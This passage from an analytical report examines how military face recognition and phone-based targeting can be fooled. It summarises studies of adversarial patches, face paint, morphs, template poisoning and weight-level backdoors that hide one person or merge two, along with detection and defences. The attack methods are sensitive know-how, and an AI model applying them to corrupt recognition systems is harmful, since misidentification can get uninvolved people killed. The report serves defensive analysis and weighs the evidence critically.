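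### Patches, paint, screens and reflections

More recent experiments have tried other materials. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, had volunteers wear a printed patch on the forehead. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), whose work in *Adversarial Camouflage* was funded by the Luxembourg Army, painted patterns on people's faces. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a pattern on a phone that the volunteer held next to their face. All three teams tried to make a system miss someone. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, also attempted impersonation, using glass to reflect one person's image over another's face. Fitzsimmons is affiliated with a US Navy research centre.

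| Physical test | Faces and setting | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 10 people on video, walking towards the camera | Similarity scores from the ArcFace model, nothing from FaceNet | ArcFace wrong in 63–72% of frames, FaceNet in 92–99% |
| Face paint (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 20 people, 1,120 photographs, five poses, two distances | Full access to four of the ten models | Average accuracy down from 99.5% to 80.2% |
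| Phone screen (Leonenkova and colleagues) | 5 people, phone next to the face | Nothing about the commercial camera | Dodging in 48–56% of trials |
| Reflected image (Fitzsimmons and Czajka) | 100 faces on a laptop screen, within 36 inches (0.9 metres) of the camera | Nothing about the five models | Intended person matched in 0–7% of frames, at a false match rate of 1% |

The patch worked well against FaceNet, a model its designers had not used, but some of this apparent transfer is probably due to a weakness in FaceNet, which seems to be easily disrupted by anything on the forehead. In a digital test, Kaznacheev and colleagues pasted a piece of a stranger's forehead onto each face. This defeated FaceNet in 64 to 68 percent of comparisons, but defeated ArcFace, another widely used model, in only about 6 percent.

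The patch worked nearly as well on real skin as in digital tests, but the paint worked much less well. The patch defeated ArcFace in 69 to 81 percent of digital comparisons, not far above its rate on video. The best paint pattern cut average accuracy to 26 percent in simulated pictures but only to 80 percent on real faces, where a random pattern left it at 95 percent. Accuracy also varied widely between models. Two versions of FaceNet recognised painted faces about half the time, while several of the larger or newer models stayed above 90 percent.

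The experiment was in some ways a hard test for the face paint, because the researchers took all of each volunteer's photographs on one day, in good light. Several painted volunteers also found that Face ID no longer unlocked their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Apple sets a strict threshold to keep strangers out, which would make dodging easier. They expect the paint to work better against searches of very large galleries for the same reason.

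The phone-screen test is the only one of the four in which researchers reported success rates against a commercial product. Leonenkova and colleagues designed the patterns on three open models, without access to the camera's software, and made new ones for each volunteer. They ran 125 trials of each method, and earlier methods succeeded in 24 to 28 percent of them. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't prevent recognition, so the effect came from the designed patterns, not from the phone covering part of the face.

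Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that models accepted up to 32.75 percent of the reflected images, but most of these matches were to the wrong person. The figure comes from ArcFace at a threshold with a 5 percent false match rate. ArcFace matched the intended person in 6.7 percent of frames and a third person, who was in neither picture, in 25.3 percent. At a 1 percent false match rate, ArcFace never matched the intended person, and the best of the five models for the attacker did so in 7.3 percent of frames.

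Even the 1 percent rate is ten thousand times higher than one in a million. At 1 percent, the formula for gallery searches gives an unaltered stranger about a 63 percent chance of matching at least one of 100 faces, so chance may explain many of the third-person matches. They still suggest a danger in dodging, which is that a disguised man's template may leave his own region and land in someone else's. If the gallery is a watchlist, the army will think he is a different wanted man. If it is a population register, the software will place an uninvolved person somewhere they have never been.

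Projected light, unlike a mask, can be changed without making a new object. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed the projector attack in *ProjAttacker* because earlier physical methods struggled to impersonate several people and often failed liveness checks, which test whether a camera is seeing a live face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues object that the attack relies on dedicated equipment and controlled lighting. It may also be conspicuous. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes visible projections on traffic signs as far from stealthy, and a man lit by a projector in a village street would be fairly easy to notice. Earlier projector attacks also worked against only one model and one camera position. *CAPAA* (2025) was designed to remove that limit, though not for faces.

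These alterations work only if someone wears, holds or stands behind them. They suit a man who wants to hide, but they would be a poor way to make an unsuspecting person look like the commander. Morphs and backdoors don't have this limitation because they act on the stored picture or the model.

### RAND's field test

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable asset from American sensors in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which uses sources up to October 2022, they found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies.

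Zhang and colleagues' main physical experiment used a Jeep, printed patches and a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested the patches against three object detectors, programs that locate things such as vehicles in a picture, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors. Digitally added patches reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches also disrupted detection at low altitude, but they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the pattern was no longer distinct. The team estimated that at realistic military distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

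This test involved detecting a car, so it is not direct evidence about identifying a person. The 100-foot figure doesn't carry over to faces either, because a stronger lens puts more pixels on the pattern at any distance. But a pattern on a face is much smaller than one on a Jeep, and its fine detail may blur while the face is still recognisable. From farther away, the software may fail to recognise the person with or without the pattern.

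Academic researchers make stronger claims. Kaznacheev and colleagues call their result a "practical and severe vulnerability", although they also describe their physical test as a proof of concept. Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that tests on living people would not change their main findings. This is hard to accept because every face they used was a flat image on a screen. RAND's team reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce some, and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

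### From a nearby camera to a drone

Drones usually film people from above, often at a steep angle, but none of these experiments filmed a face from the air. The volunteers with the forehead patch walked towards the camera and kept their head movements within 15 degrees. The painted volunteers were tested at the widest range of angles, as they also posed in profile and with their chins up and down. Good recognition software can cope with steep angles, as Grother's search for his own portrait showed, but a pattern designed for a frontal view may not work at those angles.

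Video gives the deployer many chances to get a correct result. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if an attack succeeded in 99 percent of frames, a detector working at 30 frames per second would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. FaceNet's worst result against the forehead patch was 99.4 percent of frames wrong, which at the same frame rate would still leave about 11 correct frames a minute. ArcFace's worst result would leave more than 500.

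This calculation is optimistic because RAND assumed that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern might work throughout a short glimpse of someone. Accepting a match from any single frame also produces more false matches. Combining scores over many frames should help with both problems if the camera follows the same person throughout.

An adversary in war will rarely know which model he faces. In RAND's digital test on small pictures of animals and vehicles, lacking this knowledge weakened the attack surprisingly little. A white-box attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and an attack without knowledge of the model or its training data cut it to 18 percent. But the pictures were very uniform, which the team suspected made it easy for the attacker to build a good stand-in for the model.

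Face-recognition researchers are less optimistic about transfer. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to protect people from recognition, identifies transfer to unknown commercial systems, without querying them, as a central challenge. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which covers digital impersonation, says consistently high success across models is difficult to achieve. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports the same difficulty for make-up attacks and notes that some styles look conspicuous. Still, the commercial camera's failure in about half of its trials is evidence that attacks can transfer, at least over a short distance and with five people.

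The chance to rehearse may be the biggest difference between laboratory tests and real use. Kaznacheev and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to design their patch, and visitors to the phone-screen demonstration could watch the camera's response and change the pattern. A man targeted by a drone doesn't see its scores, may not know it is overhead, and may not get a second try if his disguise fails. An opposing force with the same commercial software could rehearse for him, but the army might be using a different version or threshold.

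A simpler method may work better for someone who only wants to avoid being identified. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually give stronger anonymity than their paint. RAND similarly found that a sophisticated adversarial attack reduced a program's accuracy at naming speakers from 82 to 70 percent, while one crude way of degrading the recording reduced it to 32 percent.

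The published evidence therefore makes dodging plausible at a checkpoint or a nearby fixed camera, especially against older models. RAND's scepticism is better supported for a drone at long range. But RAND left decoys and false positives to later work, so its study gives no reason to discount impersonation.

### Detectors, extra sensors and retraining

A presentation attack detector is separate software that checks whether the face in front of the camera is genuine and live. It looks for odd textures and noise, or for signs of life such as blinking. It can pass a fake or reject a genuine face, and as in matching, reducing one error tends to increase the other.

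Fitzsimmons and Czajka set three detectors to reject 1 percent of genuine faces. The detectors then passed between 80 and 96 percent of the frames with strong reflections, and 90 to 95 percent of the pictures with no reflection. The researchers count the pictures without reflections as genuine, but all of them were photographs on a laptop screen, one of the oldest presentation attacks. They had trained two of the detectors on collections that include such attacks, but those two still missed most of them in this unfamiliar set-up. The experiment is good evidence that detectors can fail outside the conditions they were built for, but much weaker evidence that reflections are especially dangerous.

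At a busy checkpoint, a detector that rejects 1 percent of genuine faces would add many false alarms to those from the watchlist search, but a soldier can ask someone to take off a hat or turn towards the light. A drone operator can't ask a man in the street to blink, and a distant picture may lack the texture that a detector needs. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is wrong with the image. It doesn't identify the man, and it isn't evidence that he is a fighter.

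Zhang and colleagues favour combining sensors, because a printed patch that deceives a camera would not deceive radar. This helps an army find a vehicle, but radar doesn't show the faces of the people inside. Face recognition systems can add near-infrared cameras, which record light just beyond what people can see, but researchers have attacked these too. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang carried out a presentation attack on a commercial near-infrared system. People had considered this kind of system safe from images on screens. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a patch that people can't see but that affects near-infrared recognition. An attack that deceives an ordinary camera and an infrared camera at once should be harder to build, but these two results don't measure how much harder.

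The deployer also has to decide what to do when sensors disagree. RAND examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and found that two of its three types of sensor had failed to detect her correctly. A majority vote among the sensors would therefore have been wrong, even though no one was trying to deceive them.

The remaining defence is to train the model on altered images. RAND's clearest measurement comes from a simulation in which metal reflectors obscured vehicles in radar images, lowering a detection score from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining on images with reflectors raised the score to 56 percent, but this result was for the same trick used in the retraining. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that models trained against particular attacks remain vulnerable to attacks that work differently, and that this kind of training takes longer.

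Some other protections reduce ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that scrambling pictures before recognition made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent. They also tried splitting the training data between three models, so that the deployer could replace one whose details had leaked. Each model was weaker, with 10 to 12 percent accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. In the reflection experiment, MagFace resisted impersonation best but failed to recognise about 15 percent of people when nobody was attacking it. An army that chose MagFace for its resistance would miss more of the people it was looking for.

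Retraining also requires the deployer to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues think an adversarial attack can be used only once if the deployer discovers it, since known examples are easy to add to the training data. But after a successful dodge, the system reports no match, as it does when the wanted person isn't there.

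## Corrupting the stored record or the recognition model

If a picture in the gallery is false or filed under the wrong name, the system still returns the wrong name, often with a very high match score, even when it has a clear view of the face and compares it accurately. An adversary who corrupts the record does not need to go near the camera. The person misidentified wears no mask or pattern and may not know that his face is linked to someone else's file.

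An adversary can also change the model that computes the templates, without altering the records, so that it fails on one or two chosen people but works normally on everyone else.

### Two people in one photograph

Researchers first described the morph, a picture blended from two people's faces, as a way to cheat at borders. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced it with a story about a wanted criminal who asks a friend for help because he would be arrested if he travelled on his own passport. In the usual version of the scheme, the friend applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces. The picture looks enough like the friend for the clerk to accept it, and enough like the criminal for him to travel on it. The government issued the passport, so it isn't a forgery. The University of Twente's project page, *Face morphing*, describes the result as two people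 being able to use the same document.

Morphs work because every face recognition system has to tolerate some difference between two pictures of the same person. The templates of two unrelated people are nearly at right angles, so their similarity score is close to 0. A template exactly halfway between them would be 45 degrees from each and would score about 0.71 against both. Real morphs don't land exactly halfway, but they come close enough to match both people. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, 2019) gives an example in which commercial software scored photographs of the two contributors between 0.75 and 0.94 against their morph.

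Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a May 2026 update by Mei Ngan of NIST, who showed that leading developers' miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their software's vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. This is probably because software that can recognise a man despite ageing and bad light can also recognise him in a blended picture. NIST hopes that teaching the software to tell twins apart will also stop it accepting morphs.

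*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) cites several real cases of morphing in Slovenia, as well as activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the detected cases.

These cases involve identity documents, so any danger to targeting is an inference. A morphed passport could get a commander through a checkpoint that only verifies documents, but a watchlist search would still find him if the list held a genuine photograph of him. It would be worse if an army unknowingly copied a morph from a civil register into its watchlist, because the friend whose face was blended with the commander's would then match the commander's entry. Ngan and Grother note that morphs are harder to spot when the two people share the same sex, age and race, and harder still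 when they are siblings or twins, so the second man could well be a relative.

### What morph detectors find

A single-image detector checks the suspect picture for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect picture with one known to be genuine, such as a photo taken at a border gate.

NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100 percent of morphs, with a false detection rate of 1 percent, if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the share of morphs they caught could drop to well below 40 percent. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72 to 90 percent. In the 2026 update, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches roughly 72 percent of morphs and wrongly flags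 1 percent of genuine pictures. She argued that the best detectors were very close to being useful in operations.

Suppose a passport office receives 100,000 applications, ten of which contain morphs. That detector would flag about seven of the morphs and 1,000 genuine pictures, so only about 0.7 percent of the flagged pictures would be morphs. The office might cope, since it can ask applicants for another photograph. Ngan suggests running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. NIST's page for its continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, compares detectors at a stricter limit of three false detections per thousand genuine pictures. That limit would reduce the office's false alarms to about 300, but the detector would probably miss more morphs.

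In their guidance, Ngan and Grother favour keeping morphs out by not letting applicants supply their own photographs. Ideally, a trained attendant takes the photograph in person and sends it straight to the agency. A photo booth is less trustworthy, but it can work if the hardware protects the photograph cryptographically and detects presentation attacks, such as someone holding up a morph on a tablet.

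When a detector flags a picture, examiners following the guidance look for missing scars or moles and differently shaped ears, and inspect the file's metadata. They can also compare the picture with the applicant's earlier photographs or search it against the whole database. Searching with a morph usually returns the right person with a score that is high but lower than normal, though ageing, injury and poor pictures also lower scores. If an agency still has doubts, it can reject the application, keep the evidence and require the applicant to come in for a new photograph.

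An army can follow much of this advice when it photographs its own staff or its prisoners, but it has less control over pictures from a foreign register or from social media. The more consistent detectors need a second, genuine picture, and a distant face filmed from a drone is a poor substitute for one taken at a border gate. Without a good second picture, the army must rely on single-image detectors, which do badly on the unfamiliar morphs that an opposing intelligence service would have good reason to make.

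### Templates that change over time

Some systems update their templates so that they can still recognise people who age or grow a beard. Apple's Face ID, for example, can add a new sample after it recognises the phone's owner. An adversary can exploit such updates by submitting a series of pictures that gradually move the template towards his own face, each similar enough to the current template for the system to accept it.

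Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, simulated this in 2012 on a simple system that stored the average of ten pictures for each person. They used 40 people and tried all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim. Before the attack, the system accepted an impostor about 1 percent of the time. After five poisoned samples, it accepted the attacker's own face 10 to 20 percent of the time. After ten, it did so nearly half the time for most victims. The victims would have noticed little after five samples, but after ten, the system rejected most of them considerably more often.

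The attack was much harder when the system kept all its old samples. Let *n* be the number of pictures in the original average and *D* the distance between the two faces, counted in the largest steps the system will accept. If the system forgets old samples as it adds new ones, the attacker needs at least *n* × *D* pictures. If it keeps them all, he needs at least

*n* × (e^*D* − 1)

With ten original pictures and a distance of two steps, the attacker needs 20 pictures in the forgetful system and 64 in the other. The second system is more secure, but it is slower to adapt when its real user changes.

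The 2012 experiment favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the system, including the victim's template. The system also recognised several of its real users less than half the time, even without an attack. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, then showed that the attack could succeed with several templates per person, different matching methods and more realistic assumptions about the attacker.

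Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) applied the attack to neural networks in *Biometric Backdoors*. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim, doesn't know the stored template and can reach the system only through its camera. He also wants the system to keep recognising the victim, since someone who is locked out may enrol again and erase the attacker's changes. When the attacker knew the model, the attack succeeded in over 70 percent of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add a sample, compared with about 15 percent when he didn't.

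Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a defence that detects malicious updates by their tendency to keep pushing a template in the same direction. When they set the detector so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, it was wrong 7 to 14 percent of the time, but it caught over 99 percent of attacks after two samples. Genuine changes can also do this, so the system would sometimes refuse to adapt to its real user.

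In all three studies, the attacker claims to be a particular person, as he might at the gate of a base, whereas a man filmed from a distance doesn't claim to be anyone. But a watchlist that added every new sighting to the matched person's record would have a similar weakness, and could be corrupted even without an adversary. One false match would add a stranger's face to the commander's file, and the stranger would then match more easily the next time.

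### Wrong names and missing entries

Someone who can edit a watchlist doesn't need to blend faces or understand templates. The table shows what four hypothetical edits would do.

| Edit | What the operator sees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's photograph replaces the commander's | A strong match when the stranger appears | The army takes the stranger for the commander |
| A new entry for someone who isn't wanted | A strong match to that person | The army hunts that person |
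| The commander's entry disappears | No match | The commander goes unnoticed |
| The label "ally" becomes "suspect" | The correct name with a false status | The army treats a helper as an enemy |

As with the tractor dealer, the software makes no recognition error in any of these cases, so accuracy tests don't measure the risk.

A duplicate check can catch some of these edits. Ngan and Grother recommend one for passport offices, which can compare each new photograph with those they already hold. If an army ran the same check across its watchlist and other records, it could find the same face under two names. The check wouldn't reveal a deletion, a false label or a false entry for someone whose face was new to the army.

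### The records left in Afghanistan

Labels matter because armies also enrol people besides their enemies. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan* reports that coalition forces collected records of suspected terrorists and of Afghans who helped the coalition. It cites the reporter Annie Jacobsen, who said the Pentagon had hoped to collect biometrics from four in five Afghans. American troops used handheld devices that stored iris and fingerprint templates with biographical details. Biometric Update's *Urgent call to erase biometric digital ID databases in Afghanistan* reports that the data went into watchlists of foes and local allies.

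The Taliban seized some of these devices in 2021, but it is much less certain how much data they could read. ANI's *New Evidence That Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, a March 2022 news agency report, says the Taliban controlled systems that contained iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, home addresses and the names of relatives. Human Rights Watch, whose research ANI was reporting, had information from a former government adviser suggesting that the Taliban might not have access to the army and police pay system. An American special operations veteran doubted that they could open the handheld devices without outside help, though he thought Pakistan might provide it. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* calls the Taliban's access "far from clear".

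Human Rights Watch's research suggested that the Taliban had already used the data against people in some cases, according to ANI. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites earlier local reports, from 2016 and 2017, that Taliban insurgents stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. Nobody has established where the biometric data used in those scans came from, and the incidents happened years before the Taliban seized the equipment in 2021.

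These accounts are evidence that data was stolen and possibly used, not that it was altered. A thief who can read a record can use it to find the person it describes, and a more accurate record puts that person in more danger. An altered record deceives only people who still rely on that copy. If the Taliban changed a file on a captured device, a separate American database would not change unless the device could still send data to it or someone later imported the file. The captured equipment is therefore poor evidence that anyone falsified a watchlist. It doesn't rule out falsification either, because investigating who could read the data doesn't determine whether anyone changed it.

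Encryption mainly protects against theft. In 2023, the Pentagon's inspector general criticised biometric devices that lacked it, which exposed the people in their records. Encrypting the devices wouldn't stop an authorised clerk from entering false data.

### Poisoned models and backdoors

An adversary who controls some of the pictures used to train a model, or their labels, can poison the model. The Congressional Research Service lists such poisoning among the ways biometric technologies could fail, but reports no case of it. An adversary can also edit the finished model, which consists of millions of numbers called weights.

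Many backdoors need a trigger, such as an object that a person wears. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* describes a method that Qiang Zeng and colleagues at George Mason University presented in August 2025. An attacker who changes a single bit in a model's memory could, for example, make a system recognise anyone in a certain type of glasses as a company's chief executive. In their paper, the team judged the practical risk to be low because the attacker has to know the model's weights and run a program on the same physical machine. Zeng told SecurityWeek that the risk was high for an attacker with moderate resources, because companies often publish or sell their models and cloud customers often share machines. The disagreement is mostly about how often both conditions hold. A military system on an isolated network should be harder to reach than a shared commercial server.

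An adversary who wants an army to mistake an unsuspecting man for a commander would prefer a backdoor that responds to the man's unaltered face, with no separate trigger.

### Hiding one person or merging two

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, built backdoors into face recognition models by changing only the weights in the last layer, which produces the template. In one version, the model discards what a chosen person's templates have in common. What remains varies from picture to picture, so the software fails to match two pictures of that person. In the other version, the model discards what separates two chosen people, so it matches them to each other.

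Zehavi and colleagues tested FaceNet with weights from two training datasets. One test set contained ordinary pairs of faces, and the other contained strangers who looked alike, which called for a stricter threshold. The table gives the share of image pairs that the altered model judged as the attacker wanted.

| Training collection and test set | Hiding one person | Merging two people |
|---|---|---|
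| VGGFace2, ordinary pairs | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, ordinary pairs | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, lookalikes | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, lookalikes | 99.53% | 67.52% |

Accuracy on other people never fell by more than 0.19 percentage points. The team also hid ten celebrities individually, with success rates of 97.02 to 98.31 percent. It merged four pairs of people who looked very different from each other, including Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, with success rates of 98.14 to 98.47 percent. When the team hid all ten celebrities in one model, accuracy on other people fell from 99.35 to 98.87 percent, and each backdoor worked almost as well as before. Different attackers could therefore add backdoors to the same model without knowing about each other.

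The stricter threshold made hiding slightly easier and merging much harder, as the geometry of dodging and impersonation would suggest. An army that searches a huge gallery needs a very strict threshold to limit false alerts, so merging might succeed less often there than the 98 percent for the celebrity pairs. Hiding would probably work at least as well on each picture, but video would give the army many chances at a correct match, as it would against a forehead patch.

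The attacker needs full knowledge of the model's structure and weights, a way to replace its last layer before the deployer installs it, and some pictures of the chosen people. The attacker doesn't need the training data, the gallery, the threshold or access to the system once it is in use. Zehavi and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it as an improved version. This scenario looks plausible because developers often retrain only the last layer to adapt a model to a new task. The attack would be harder against a company that keeps its model private, unless the attacker worked there or had broken in.

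This was a laboratory test on an open-source model, using pairs of photographs, and it doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a targeting system. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* that the structure of the templates in several leading models partly protects those models against the attack. They also proposed a way for an attacker to overcome this protection.

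### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

If a test searches once for each of 10,000 people who have one photograph in the gallery, a miss rate of 0.15 percent means the software misses 15 of them. If a backdoor hides one more person in the test, the software misses 16, and the rate rises to 0.16 percent. Nobody would notice such a small change, and the hidden person probably wouldn't be in the test anyway.

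A merger is even harder to detect. A group of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so at a false match rate of one in a million, a test that compares each pair once would produce about 50 false matches. Merging two of the people adds one more. The tester sees only the total and, unlike the attacker, doesn't know which pair to check.

A deployer can do better by testing the model on the people on its watchlist. If it has several genuine photographs of each person, it can check whether the model matches them to each other. A backdoor that makes the model fail to match 97 percent of the pairs of one man's photographs would be obvious in his results. A backdoor that merges two people's identities is harder to find because the second person may not be on the watchlist or in any other collection the deployer holds.

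### Protecting records and models

A digital signature is a cryptographic check that fails if anyone changes the signed data. An army could sign each watchlist photograph together with its name and status when it creates the entry, which would expose a later swap or a changed label. Separate signatures wouldn't reveal a missing entry, so the army would also have to sign the whole list. But a signature can't establish that the original entry was true. A signed morph or informant's lie would pass the check just as a genuine record would, and a signature wouldn't have exposed the outdated record behind the Minab strike. A system that automatically updates templates and signs the results will also sign poisoned ones.

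A change log records who added, edited or deleted an entry, when, and on whose authority. It is useful against insiders if they can't edit the log and someone reads it. An army that discovers a false entry can also use the log to find everything else the same person changed, and to warn other states that copied the entry. Requiring a second person to approve each change would make a secret edit harder, but that person may know no more about whoever is in the photograph than the person making the change.

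Models need similar protection. A deployer can check that the model file it installs is identical to the one the supplier released, which would reveal any changes made in transit. This check can't detect a backdoor planted by the supplier or by whoever made the public model the supplier started from. It also wouldn't catch attacks such as OneFlip, which change the model in memory after the machine has loaded it. The deployer therefore has to know where the original weights came from, who retrained them and who can run programs on the machine.

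Most existing backdoor detectors look for triggers, so they are poorly suited to detecting the changes Zehavi and colleagues made. The team found a way to detect its own attack by analysing the model's weights, then designed a version that evades this analysis. A clean result from such a check therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe to deploy.

Comparing the model with a separately built one looks more promising, because an attacker would have to corrupt both in the same way. The deployer could run the watchlist and a large set of other faces through both models and investigate the people on whom they disagree. The models must have different origins, since two products that started from the same public weights might share a backdoor.

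If an army accepts a match only when two models agree, one corrupted model can't make it mistake a stranger for the commander, but that model can still hide him. If the army accepts a match from either model, hiding him becomes much harder, but the army also accepts every false match from either one. It could use the stricter rule before a strike and the looser one when it only wants to flag a match for an analyst to review. Neither rule protects against a false record, because two uncorrupted models will both match a man to a file that contains his photograph under someone else's name.

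An army that sends pictures to a company's server can still compare the model's answers with another model's. But it usually can't inspect the model's weights, and the company may replace the model without the army noticing, so the army would have to repeat the comparison regularly.

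## Phones and SIM cards as stand-ins for a person

Face recognition can confuse two people who look alike. A search for a phone number produces almost no false matches, because the number must match exactly. The errors come from treating the phone as a stand-in for its owner. People lend, lose, sell and switch off their phones, and an army that tracks a phone number can kill someone other than the person it was looking for.

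### From the phone to the person

Suppose the army hunting the militia commander has no recent picture of him, but has a number that it believes is his. To find him through it, the army has to be right that the number belongs to him, that he is carrying the phone now, and that the phone is where the system places it. The chance that all of this is true is

P(the number is his) × P(he has the phone, if the number is his) × P(the location is right, if he has the phone)

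An army that is 90 percent sure of each of the three inferences placing a commander at a phone's location would be right about all three only 73 percent of the time. Even when an inference is wrong, the commander may be there by chance, for example if he is sitting beside the son who borrowed his phone. The calculation also leaves out whether he is a lawful target.

| What the army assumes | Accident | Evasion | Deception |
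|---|---|---|---|
| The number belongs to him | The record still names him after he has sold the phone | He uses a phone registered to someone else | An informant falsely says that another man's number is his |
| He is carrying the phone | He has lent it to his son | He swaps SIM cards with other people | He gives it to someone he wants the army to follow |
| The phone is where the system places it | Damaged phone masts leave only a rough position | He switches it off | The phone sends a false position |

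Reporters have described lent phones, swapped SIM cards and imprecise phone locations in wars, and the American strike in Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010 may have resulted from a phone number linked to the wrong man. An adversary might also pass someone a phone to get him killed, or make a phone send a false position, but there seems to be no well-documented strike of either kind.

### American strikes guided by phones

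In February 2014, Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept that the NSA was relying mainly on electronic surveillance, rather than human intelligence, to locate people for drone strikes. They wrote that the CIA or the military would order a strike based on a phone's activity and location, without using agents or informants on the ground to confirm that the person holding it was the intended target.

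The reporters' main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's most secret raids and strikes. He had also worked with the NSA. The other sources were Brandon Bryant, a former drone sensor operator, and the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, according to Latin Post (2014). The Daily Dot reports that the anonymous operator estimated that 90 percent of the intelligence used to justify drone strikes came from phone tracking. That figure is his impression of the operations he knew about, and the documents don't include a count that could confirm it.

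The NSA declined to answer the reporters' questions. Caitlin Hayden, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, told The Intercept that American assessments did not rely on a single piece of information, but would not say whether the government ever ordered a strike without human intelligence. Her answer doesn't really contradict the operator's account, because a phone's location, movements and the numbers it calls are separate pieces of information, but all of them are about the wrong person if the phone belongs to someone other than the target.

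### Swapped and borrowed SIM cards

The operator said that targets had learned how the NSA found them. Some had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their identity in the American system, according to the article, which is quoted in Reason's *When NSA Error Leads to Innocent People's Deaths*. If a target carries one of the 16 cards and other people have the rest, a drone crew that picks a card at random has about a 6 percent chance of following him.

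Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data* quotes the operator describing meetings at which some Taliban leaders put their SIM cards in a bag, mixed them up and handed them out again. If the agency's records correctly link ten men to their phone numbers and the men shuffle their cards at random, on average nine of those links will then be wrong.

Impersonating a particular person's face is much harder than hiding one's own, but swapping SIM cards does both jobs. The leader can no longer be found by his own number, and whoever receives his card passes for him. If the ten men are all Taliban leaders, a missile aimed at one may kill another, who is also a lawful target. But the operator said that other targets, who didn't know they were being tracked, lent their phones to friends, children and spouses. The borrowers hadn't agreed to act as decoys, and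 the owners hadn't meant them to.

An agency may notice that a SIM card has moved to a different handset, or that the card's user has started calling different people. Either change is a sign that the agency's record may be out of date, but it doesn't identify the new user.

### How precisely a phone can be located

American special forces used a system code-named GILGAMESH to locate phones from drones. In *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace*, Schneier explains that a device attached to the drone locates the SIM card or handset as the aircraft circles, and that this fails if the target switches the phone off or often swaps SIM cards with colleagues. According to The Daily Dot, NSA documents say the system is accurate to within 30 feet (9 metres). A circle of that radius covers about 260 square metres, which could include several flats on each floor of an apartment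 block.

Human Rights Watch examined phone tracking in Gaza and concluded that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a human target, because people in war zones may suddenly change numbers or devices. It also found that the two usual ways of locating a phone, from the phone masts in range or from its GPS data, are too inaccurate for precision attacks. Israel had cut the power lines in Gaza and bombing had damaged the telephone network, which would make mast-based estimates less accurate.

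The criticism of mast data is convincing, but the claim that GPS is too inaccurate is less certain. GPS can often locate a phone to within a few metres outdoors, although it does much worse inside buildings. Even with a more accurate location for the phone, the army would still have to guess who was carrying it.

### How Lavender produced names

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) is the most detailed public account of a targeting system that relies on phone data. The investigation, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. But in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified.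 Officers in the second group have little reason to invent damaging details.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly all of them by their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers did not provide a full list of the characteristics it used, but the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book in 2021 about a very similar machine. Transcend's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a repost of the longer English version of the investigation, gives three of the book's examples of such characteristics: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address.

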